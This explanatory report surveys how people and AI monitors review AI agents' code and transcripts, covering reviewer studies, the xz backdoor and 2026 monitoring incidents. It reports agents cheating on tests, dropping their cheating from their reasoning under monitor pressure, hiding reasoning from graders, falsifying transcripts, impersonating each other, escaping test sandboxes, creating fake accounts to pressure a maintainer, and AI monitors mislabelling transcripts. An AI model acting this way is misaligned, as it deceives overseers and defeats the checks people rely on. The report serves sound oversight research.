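In a 2013 study, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the best scores may have come from developers who flagged more issues overall.

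Those developers knew they were looking for security problems, but reviewers of ordinary pull requests usually focus on other things. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 participants, mostly working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations, without mentioning security. The change had two versions, and both failed to check what a user had typed in. One version allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which a user's input becomes a command to the database. The other let the program accept a negative number, which a user could exploit.

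About two thirds of the people given the first version found the flaw, but only about a fifth of those given the second did. The two flaws had the same cause and a similar remedy. Many participants therefore probably recognised a famous attack without checking more generally what a user could type in. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind. Another 20 people found it, and 60 never did. Some had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

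A second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), directly tested the effect of instructions. 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of user-registration code that wrote passwords to an error log and protected them with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Some participants received no special instructions, and others were told to look for security problems.

| Planted flaw | Found without a security prompt | Found with a security prompt |
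|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative number accepted (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password written to a log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The 2021 figures in the last column count people who found the flaw on either their first or second look, while the 2022 figures come from separate groups. Other groups in 2022 also received a security checklist, but it brought no significant further improvement, even when it listed only items relevant to the change they were reviewing.

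Adding a second reviewer would help much less than instructing the first. If 3% of uninstructed reviewers notice the logged password, two of them working independently would catch it about 6% of the time, whereas a single instructed reviewer caught it 46% of the time. One uninstructed participant who missed the outdated password protection explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." That may be true at a large company, but a small open-source project may have nobody else to do one.

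These rates don't carry over directly to real projects. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, whereas a maintainer knows the project and has to deal with the consequences of the review. But more than two thirds of the people who opened the 2022 experiment dropped out, and those who finished may have been unusually diligent. A security reminder may also work better once in an experiment than when it is repeated on every pull request for a year.

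### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people use a coding agent on six short Python tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five.

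In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often that check could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

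Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Recent experience with the agent may matter too. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when the agent did a task correctly in between. The second group contained six people, so this is weak evidence that a single success can make people less vigilant.

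These were functional bugs, not security flaws, and the participants had asked for the code themselves. A maintainer reviewing a stranger's pull request might be more suspicious, especially if they know an AI wrote it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

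*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the code with that label for longer, up to 60% longer where it was more complex, but their eye movements suggested that they did not inspect it more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not measure whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

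Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers had to accept or reject a proposed revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but complexity did. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This is worrying if agents submit large changes, because reviewers may approve the code they understand least.

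Reviewers' beliefs about the author can also affect how they judge code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code under different labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference, but engineers rated identical code as better and more secure when the label named a principal engineer instead of a junior one. The effect was small, but an agent that invents an identity could exploit it by claiming to be senior. Partway through the study, the researchers made at least one comment compulsory because some engineers had left none, even on code with planted bugs.

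Authorship labels can also sway people after they have made a choice. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 125 participants, mostly Master's students, to choose between two AI-written fixes for a vulnerability. They then falsely told participants that a human had written one of them. Most disregarded this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix.

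Few experiments have tested people against an AI system that deliberately gives bad advice. *Helpful or Harmful?*, a 2026 study of AI-assisted security fixes, cites one in which Serafini and colleagues manipulated ChatGPT to recommend MD5, the outdated method that Braz and colleagues also planted. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the 76 participants' reliance on the advice. Because they were writing code, they may have been less inclined to look for faults than people reviewing someone else's.

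Asking people to think about security will not help those who don't know what secure code looks like. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) had 44 professional developers write security-related code with and without GitHub Copilot. They knew that the researchers would assess security, but none wrote a fully secure program, and many did not realise that their programs had security flaws. In the 2022 review experiment, some reviewers missed the outdated password protection even though they had been told to look for security problems. Their most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience.

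### Accidental and disguised flaws

An author who adds a flaw by accident usually describes the change honestly and will fix the problem when a reviewer points it out, but one who hides a flaw on purpose writes the description to draw attention away from it and may argue with anyone who objects. Participants in the experiments read the code on their own, whereas Demir also had to deal with an author who was trying to change his mind.

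Reviewers would not necessarily do worse against an attacker than they did in the experiments. To find many accidental flaws, a reviewer has to think of something that is missing, such as a check for negative numbers. Malware, however, needs code to carry out the attack, and that code can look out of place. For example, lines that fetch other software have no obvious purpose in a crash fix like the one for myNetwork. A deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake is harder to catch, because the reviewer has the same difficulty as Braz's participants and is also given a misleading description. Even after finding the flaw, the reviewer cannot easily prove bad intent.

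Attackers can also try more than once. If a reviewer caught 80% of malicious changes, an attacker who made three independent attempts would get at least one through about half the time. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a maintainer who has caught one will be suspicious of the next. That suspicion helps less against an attacker who comes back under a new name, as the myNetwork agent considered doing.

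Reviewers also have far more to find in experiments than in ordinary work. Every participant in the two studies by Braz and colleagues reviewed code that contained a vulnerability, while a maintainer can go for years without seeing a malicious pull request. None of the experiments described here measured how often reviewers catch malicious code from an author trying to deceive them. Their results are for particular mistakes, so they can't be used as the chance of catching a dishonest agent.

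### "Hypocrite commits" to Linux

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, came closer to a real test by using false identities to send a handful of small patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each patch was meant to fix a minor problem while introducing a vulnerability. They called these patches "hypocrite commits" and said they had stepped in before any could be merged.

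When the work became widely known in 2021, many kernel developers were furious that the researchers had experimented on volunteers without their consent. A leading maintainer banned contributions from the university, and Wu and Lu withdrew their paper. They had presented the experiment as evidence that such attacks were feasible, but the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch. The experiment included too few patches to estimate a detection rate.

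During the clean-up, kernel developers re-reviewed 435 earlier contributions from people at the university, nearly all of which seem to have been made in good faith. They found 39 that needed fixing and another 25 whose errors later patches had already corrected. Maintainers had accepted all of these, so dozens of honest mistakes had passed the same review process that reportedly stopped the deliberate flaws.

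The deception also made a lot of work for the reviewers, even though it reportedly put no faulty code in the kernel. Once they knew that someone at the university had lied to them, they could no longer trust its other contributions, and many people spent time rereading old work. A company that catches an agent hiding one change would similarly be unable to trust everything else the agent had submitted, and an agent can submit far more than a university department.

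### The xz backdoor

The attacker who targeted xz, a compression program included in many versions of Linux, became one of its maintainers. Lasse Collin had looked after the project for years, largely alone. In 2021, the attacker began sending in useful patches under the name Jia Tan. In 2022, other accounts with little visible history complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had been dealing with long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby project.

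Jia Tan gradually took on more of the work, gained the power to publish releases, and in early 2024 published two containing a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that ran the software. Many people who have studied the case suspect that the impatient users were fake identities, but nobody has publicly established who was behind them or Jia Tan.

Code review did not expose the backdoor. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was testing something else when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoored releases were mostly in test versions of Linux, so relatively few ordinary users had installed them. If the backdoor had not slowed logins, or if Freund had ignored the delay, it could have spread to a huge number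 of servers.

Reviewing strangers' pull requests more carefully would have helped little here, because Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning trust and by the end could approve their own work. The attacker got in because an exhausted maintainer brought in a helper, which is the obvious remedy for exhaustion. Projects that depend on one tired volunteer therefore have a security problem even if that volunteer is an excellent reviewer.

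The myNetwork agent applied similar pressure within days, and was far clumsier than Jia Tan, who did years of real work first. An agent could in principle be just as patient, and patience would be much easier for it than for a person.

### How closely do people read agents' changes?

Reviewers now face a lot of AI-written code, but the exact amount is hard to determine because they can seldom tell which lines a person wrote. Among the Microsoft engineers Butler and colleagues studied in late 2025, 98% used AI to generate code, and 55% did so often or always. Rahman and colleagues cite several 2026 studies in which open-source developers complain that AI has made contributions much easier to produce but not to review.

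People do not review all of the pull requests that agents submit. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma et al., 2026) compared agents' and humans' pull requests in the same projects. About 71% of the agents' pull requests received a recorded review. Of those, 58% were reviewed only by other automated agents, 34% by both agents and people, and 8% only by people. These figures imply that a person left a recorded review on about 30% of the agents' pull requests. People probably read more than that, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting.

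When people do take part, they may not be independent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that the only human reviewer of an agent's pull request is often the person who asked the agent to write it. This person is checking someone else's work if the agent counts as the author, but approving their own if the agent is a tool. In either case, I would not treat them as fully independent for catching concealment, because they want the task finished and have usually already heard the agent's account of what it did.

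That study also found that agents' pull requests spend less time in review and get fewer comments than human ones, even per changed line. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code. Both findings can be true because an agent can answer a comment within minutes, so several rounds may take less time than one exchange with a busy colleague.

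None of this measures how long anyone spent reading the code. Projects record when a pull request opened and when someone approved it, and most of the time in between may be waiting. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, points out that this time can also include writing the code, because developers sometimes open a pull request before the work is ready for review.

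*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that approval is becoming a formality. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests during 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell by half. Comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 per review in people's first reviews to 0.79 in their latest. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments.

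Agents may have been writing better code, which would give reviewers less to comment on and more reason to approve. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and could not rule this out. They did find that the typical size of the pull requests stayed about the same, and that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. They think habit under a growing workload fits the evidence best. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing backlog but doesn't show that reviewers read less carefully.

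Even if the reviewers were right to trust agents more, their trust would be based on how often the agents had made honest mistakes. A reviewer who has approved 200 good changes has learned that the agent usually writes good code, but much less about what it would do if it had something to hide, because that situation may never have come up.

### Is human review still worth the cost?

One argument against relying on human reviewers is that careful review takes too much time. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. These times included getting the agent to write the code, and each task involved only a single function. At 40 such changes a day, the longer time would add up to more than seven hours, leaving almost no time for other work. The shorter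 time would add up to less than four hours, so a busy reviewer would probably choose it.

When malicious code is rare, it is hard to justify spending more review time looking for it. Suppose that one change in 10,000 is malicious and a review takes 15 minutes. Reviewers would spend 2,500 hours per malicious change submitted, or 5,000 hours per malicious change caught if they caught half of them. Few projects could spend that much time if catching malware were the only benefit.

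Code review has benefits besides finding malicious code. It catches ordinary bugs and some security problems, and it ensures that someone other than the author understands the code. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects that concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), who studied Google's Chromium OS project, also describe review as effective at finding vulnerabilities, although some still escape when it is mandatory.

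Those findings come from a time when people wrote most of the code. Reviewers now evidently miss some flaws in code written by AI agents that an automatic scanner can flag. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran such a scanner over 675 security-related pull requests by AI agents. The scanner flagged at least one new potential vulnerability in 104 of them, including some that projects had accepted. Scanners raise false alarms, so not all of these were real.

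On balance, the evidence supports keeping human review without expecting every approval to give the same protection. Telling reviewers to look for security problems takes almost no effort and made a large difference in the 2022 experiment. It makes most sense for changes that handle passwords, install other software or affect how a project publishes releases, since a reviewer cannot give every change the same attention. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers, so that no one person handles too many of an agent's changes, and having someone recheck long runs of approvals. They tested neither measure, and both would take time from people who already have too much to read.

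## Can AI reviewers and monitors find what people miss?

An AI reviewer can read every line of every pull request without getting tired, and a monitor can read the hundreds of steps an agent took to produce one. Both find things people miss, but how much they find depends heavily on what they can read. Monitors have done best when they could read the agent's chain of thought. However, developers can accidentally make that evidence unreliable, and some agents write excuses in their chain of thought instead of a plan that a monitor could recognize.

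### What each record can show

Suppose the recipe agent changed the units against orders, described the change as a spelling fix and wrote that all tests passed. An automated checker could look for this in the finished change, in the log of the agent's actions or in its chain of thought.

| Record | Evidence of concealment it may hold | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Finished change | A change of units under a description that mentions only spelling | Anything the agent did outside the project's files, and its reasons |
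| Actions | A failed test, or no test at all, before the claim that all tests passed | The agent's purpose, and any step whose log entry is missing or false |
| Chain of thought | A plan to pass the change off as a spelling fix | Any plan the agent never wrote down |

A checker that sees only the finished change can still be useful, because it reads code that people skim. Anthropic has used its own AI code reviewer on most of its pull requests, and the share that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to the software company Tessl. The tool reported issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues each. For changes under 50 lines, it reported issues in 31%, with an average of 0.5, according to InfoQ (2026). People need the most help with long changes, since the developers in the experiment by Singh and colleagues accepted more incorrect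 revisions when the code was more complex.

Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. This suggests few false alarms, although busy engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it. The rate doesn't measure how many problems the tool missed. The figures also come from ordinary work, where malicious code is presumably very rare, so they are weak evidence of how often the tool would catch it.

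The tool doesn't approve changes. InfoQ reports that some developers questioned its price of $15 to $25 per pull request and its review time of about 20 minutes. At $20 each, reviewing 40 pull requests a day would cost $800 a day, which a company might accept but a volunteer maintainer could not afford.

Other companies let AI approve code. At the software company Intercom, agents drive over 93% of pull requests in the two main codebases, and over 19% are approved automatically with no human reviewer, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*. The company argues that small, frequent changes are easier to check and undo. That argument works well for ordinary bugs, which tend to show up once the code is running, but less well for concealed malicious changes, because nobody undoes a change until they know something is wrong with it.

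A finished result can also look good when the agent cheated to get it. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's study of four AI companies, says that 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. The log of an agent's actions can expose some of this, along with misconduct outside the code. For example, a monitor could have detected the myNetwork agent creating the Lena Brandt account.

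An agent's actions are often ambiguous. Opening a second GitHub account or deleting a temporary file, for example, may be part of the job. Flagging every such action will overwhelm a monitor's operators with false alarms, but a monitor that assumes they are harmless will miss real misconduct. The agent's chain of thought can help because it may include the reason for the action.

### What happened when OpenAI monitored reasoning

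The best-known demonstration of AI monitoring is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, published in March 2025 by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They used GPT-4o to monitor a reasoning model that had learned during training to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. GPT-4o caught 60% of the cheating when it read only the agent's actions, and 95% when it could also read the agent's reasoning.

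GPT-4o was the weaker of the two models, but it didn't need to match the agent's programming skill because the agent often wrote plainly that it was going to get around the tests.

Baker and colleagues then used the monitor in training, reducing the agent's reward when the monitor flagged its reasoning. A little of this pressure helped, but with more of it, the agent kept cheating and stopped writing about it, so the monitor no longer caught most of the cheating. The agent could avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by leaving its plan to cheat out of its reasoning.

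The researchers advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, even though its behaviour may then improve less. Developers who follow this advice have to leave some undesirable reasoning in place so that monitors can still find it.

A later study, *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025), found an even larger advantage in some settings. When nobody had pushed the models to hide their reasoning, monitors caught about 96% to 98% of misconduct by reading the reasoning and 8% to 20% by reading the actions. These rates, like OpenAI's, are specific to the tasks tested. Reading the reasoning helps most when the actions look like normal work.

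Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on a model's chain of thought by accident. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month from April and added technical safeguards. The accident makes reasoning that looks harmless somewhat weaker evidence of good behaviour, though it doesn't prove that any Claude model learned to hide its reasoning.

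Anthropic had also noticed in February that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had apparently learned to do this on tasks that did mention one. Anthropic went back to a version from before the behavior began, discarding three days of training. A model that has learned to write for a reviewer may make its work sound better to human and AI reviewers without improving it.

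### When the reasoning contains an excuse

Baker's agent was easy to catch because it described its cheating as cheating. The agents in the 2026 incidents were often less direct. Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it targeted were simulated. In another incident, the model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A monitor looking for an admission of bad intent would have found a correct warning about the attack, followed by a reason to disregard that warning.

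noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes a monitor that was persuaded by the model's reasoning. Reading an agent's reasoning shows a monitor what the agent plans to do, but it also gives the monitor the agent's account of its actions before any other.

A monitor is harder to persuade if it has facts that don't come from the agent. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run a monitor that reads a model's thinking, actions and network activity, and to tell that monitor what the exercise allows. Such a monitor could have compared the myNetwork agent's messages with a list of permitted targets. The maintainer would not have been on that list, regardless of the agent's theory about who the maintainer was.

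### How Anthropic checks its own agents

Anthropic has published more than most companies about checking its own agents. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, its deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, says Claude writes about 80% of the company's merged code. Claude is also the primary reviewer, while engineers set the aims and make the final decisions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers two kinds of protection. One is delayed monitoring, where a model reads transcripts after the agent has acted. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic runs two such monitors over its internal traffic at various sampling rates, one of which uses Claude Opus 4.6. The other kind acts before any harm is done and includes pull request review, classifiers that can block an agent's action, and sandboxes. Anthropic also has an automated reviewer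 check changes to its infrastructure code before they merge.

Delayed monitoring works well enough for harm that people can undo. If an agent slips an unauthorised edit into the codebase and a monitor flags it a day later, an engineer can still remove the edit and look for others. But if the agent sends a lie to an outside maintainer, nobody can unsend it once the monitor flags it. The *Risk Report* therefore treats reversible and irreversible threats separately.

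Anthropic's argument that risk is low depends on its models being unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to thezvi's summary of the evidence in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critique, the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their chain of thought, disguising their actions and misbehaving only when it is safe to do so. A model planning something catastrophic would therefore have to think about it at length in writing, and a monitor would probably catch it at least once.

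A scheme with many steps gives Anthropic many chances to catch it at least once. Suppose a scheme takes 40 steps and the monitor has a one in ten chance of catching each. If those chances are independent, the model gets through all 40 undetected about 1.5% of the time. But the chances may not be independent. If the monitor mistakes the whole scheme for legitimate work, it will probably make the same mistake at every step, so checking 40 steps is little more likely to catch the scheme than checking one.

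Thezvi mainly objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, because a model with strong covert abilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them. Anthropic lists this among its limitations, saying that its models may have stronger covert abilities, or recognise evaluations more often, than it believes. It adds that abilities could change suddenly as models grow, and that some misconduct may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find and more harmful than expected. It accepts that many of its other claims fail if its claim about covert abilities is wrong.

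### Catch rates and what happened in practice

A company can test a monitor by giving it staged transcripts of an agent misbehaving and counting how many it flags. According to URIBurner, monitors in METR's study caught more than 80% in artificial scenarios. This rate isn't comparable to the much lower rates at which most human reviewers found planted flaws, because the monitors were looking for an agent's misconduct, while many of the people were looking for ordinary bugs in code they had never seen.

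Later filters can also discard a transcript that a monitor flagged correctly, so that no person sees it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag staged attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a person. The flagging rate alone can mislead. In a hypothetical system where a monitor flags 90% of attacks, a filter passes on 60% of those, and people recognise 80% of the attacks they receive, the whole system catches 43%.

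OpenAI instead reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. It concluded that the information then public was not enough for outsiders to judge how well either company's monitoring worked overall.

People can also dismiss a correct flag during final review. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use longer than they should have been. It is tightening its rules for dismissing flags. The warnings were about training tasks, not agents hiding their actions, but a tired reviewer with a long list of flags could make the same mistake with a transcript.

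The July incidents were a harder test of monitoring than any staged attack. Anthropic had been monitoring its internal coding agents, but for evaluations it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It began searching its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then, the earliest incident Anthropic reported that month was about three months old. US Representative Casar's office objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

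AI monitors can miss incidents because they aren't given all the relevant transcripts. Anthropic used AI agents to scan roughly 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The scan left out a set of transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic discovered them in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organization, and found a fourth incident among them, from January.

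Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude read those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No team of people could have read that many transcripts, so the search was only possible with AI review.

Finding all four known cases again is a weak test of the search. A search that catches 75% of such cases would still find all four about a third of the time. Earlier searches had also already found these four, so they may be easier to find than any that remain.

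After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that monitors evaluations in real time. When a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for training, with changes meant to avoid rewarding a model for evading it, the problem Baker and colleagues had found. It also extended delayed monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

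Outsiders have had limited ways to check all this. Three METR researchers wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The researchers could check whether the argument was coherent, but not whether the monitors performed as described.

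### Can a model judge its own relatives?

At Anthropic, Claude models review code and transcripts produced by other Claude models. One objection is that the reviewer will make the same errors as the author. If a model doesn't realise that a vacation program should reject negative numbers, a reviewer built on the same model may not either, and a second or third copy would add little. This is a serious problem for flaws that look like honest mistakes, which are also the hardest for people to find.

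The other objection is that an AI reviewer may side with the agent. It could do so unintentionally, accepting the agent's arguments because it would have made the same ones, or it could do so on purpose. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of simulations in which models from across the industry covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The mislabelling is especially concerning because a monitor's job is largely to label transcripts. The scenarios were artificial and high-stakes, so they show that models can behave this way but don't establish that monitors in actual use do.

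Still, an AI reviewer may notice an attack even when a copy of the same model failed to stop itself from carrying it out. A reviewer starts fresh, with no unfinished task of its own, while the myNetwork agent had spent many hours on an attack and had a reason to find it acceptable. Claude helped Demir recognise that attack even though another Claude model had written it. When Mythos 5 itself was given enough facts and asked directly, it usually recognised that the attack would harm a real person.

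The reviewer can also be a different model from the one it reviews. GPT-4o caught a more capable model, and a company can use a competitor's model as a monitor. This should reduce shared errors, but it won't eliminate them if the models learned from much of the same text. A different model can also be lenient. The AI judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested on coding sessions accepted more than half of the claims that the logs did not support, though nothing suggests that it was deliberately favoring the agents.

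Anthropic asked Mythos 5, a Claude model, to review the draft *Risk Report*, which was partly about Mythos 5 itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and that Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began by declaring the model's conflict of interest. It did criticize the draft, and thezvi notes that it shared one of his own concerns about Anthropic's evidence. But the conflict remained, and readers can't tell from those criticisms whether the model withheld others.

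On balance, AI review is worth using despite the risk of shared errors, because a reviewer that shares half of the author's errors still catches some of the rest. That risk is a reason to use more than one model and to keep people involved. Five approvals from copies of one model shouldn't count as five independent opinions, since the copies are likely to miss the same problems.

### Agents in teams check less

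Adding more AI reviewers can also fail because each may leave safety to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model and found that agents in teams often did this.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal if missed. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between safety and money. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching enough of the 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

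The researchers gave the job either to one agent or to a team of a manager and eight coders, who each handled one part. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. More capable models did not always do worse in teams. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

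The researchers tried giving every coder a dedicated reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these arrangements worked reliably, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only in some cases.

Transcripts from the sepsis task suggest that teams were less safe because their agents were less likely to run the complete program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to try to fix it, and more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the five models, a single agent's safety score was 24 points higher than a team's. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no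 longer statistically significant. This explanation fit the news task less well.

The most reliable approach was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Either measure alone was less reliable.

None of these agents was trying to hide anything, and all ran on Claude models, so the study doesn't measure how well a team catches concealment. But it suggests that a company should not count on each AI reviewer to catch what the others miss. If each checks only its own part of a change, none may run the finished program or compare the result with what the user asked for. One reviewer should do both and have the authority to stop the merge.

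### Monitors that read internal activity

Some deception never appears in the text that monitors read. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to keep a grader from detecting its actions but wrote none of this in its scratchpad. Anthropic could find this reasoning only by examining the numbers the model computes as it works.

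Tools such as the activation verbaliser turn those numbers into words. The verbaliser described the Git clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Anthropic’s Interpretability Research* lists a related method, under December 2025, that trains language models to answer questions about their own internal activity. An operator could ask such a system whether an agent expects anyone to check its work, without waiting for the agent to write about it.

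Errors in these descriptions are hard to spot because there is no original text to compare them with, as there is when a monitor quotes an agent's written reasoning. If a tool like the verbaliser reports that the model was thinking about avoiding detection, an investigator can still check whether that fits what the agent did next. For now, the descriptions seem most useful for choosing which transcripts to examine more closely.

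## How do investigators find out what an agent hid?

Investigators usually rely mainly on the agent's transcript, but a transcript can have gaps or, as at OpenAI in July 2026, false entries. They therefore look for a second record of the same events and compare the two. The most detailed investigations published in 2026 covered the attack on Hugging Face, the break-ins during Anthropic's own tests, and AISI's July runs. In each one, AI models helped read records too long for people to read in full. The organisation that had run the agents also held the evidence in all three cases.

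### Two records of one attack

To work out what OpenAI's agents had done, Wijk and colleagues used about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board where the agents had planned the attack. The copy, which OpenAI made on 20 July, contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to send to one another. Wijk and colleagues identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages.

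The message board was useful to investigators because when an agent falsified an entry in its own transcript, this did not change the messages it had already posted or the transcripts of the agents that had read them. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed much of what happened by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

They also used the board to estimate how much activity was missing from the transcripts. They randomly sampled 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the step at which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it because some were incomplete.

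A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If the team had found 92 of the messages, for example, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. The check also doesn't cover agents that never used the board. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for contact with the board, so an agent that misbehaved alone would probably be missing from both records.

Agents might also have tampered with the board. Their known attempts to edit or delete messages had failed, but towards the end of the period they gained administrator access to the package store that held the board. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but they couldn't rule it out. Agents had also impersonated one another on the board, and eventually developed a way to sign their messages. An investigator therefore couldn't trust the name on a message without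 finding the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

If OpenAI had saved each message to a separate system as it arrived, investigators could have checked directly for deletions. They would also have had the messages from an earlier board that agents used in June. OpenAI says it erased that board on 6 July, when it replaced the package store while dealing with a security vulnerability.

### AI analysts that sided with the agents

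Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents often managed other agents. The team estimates it used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

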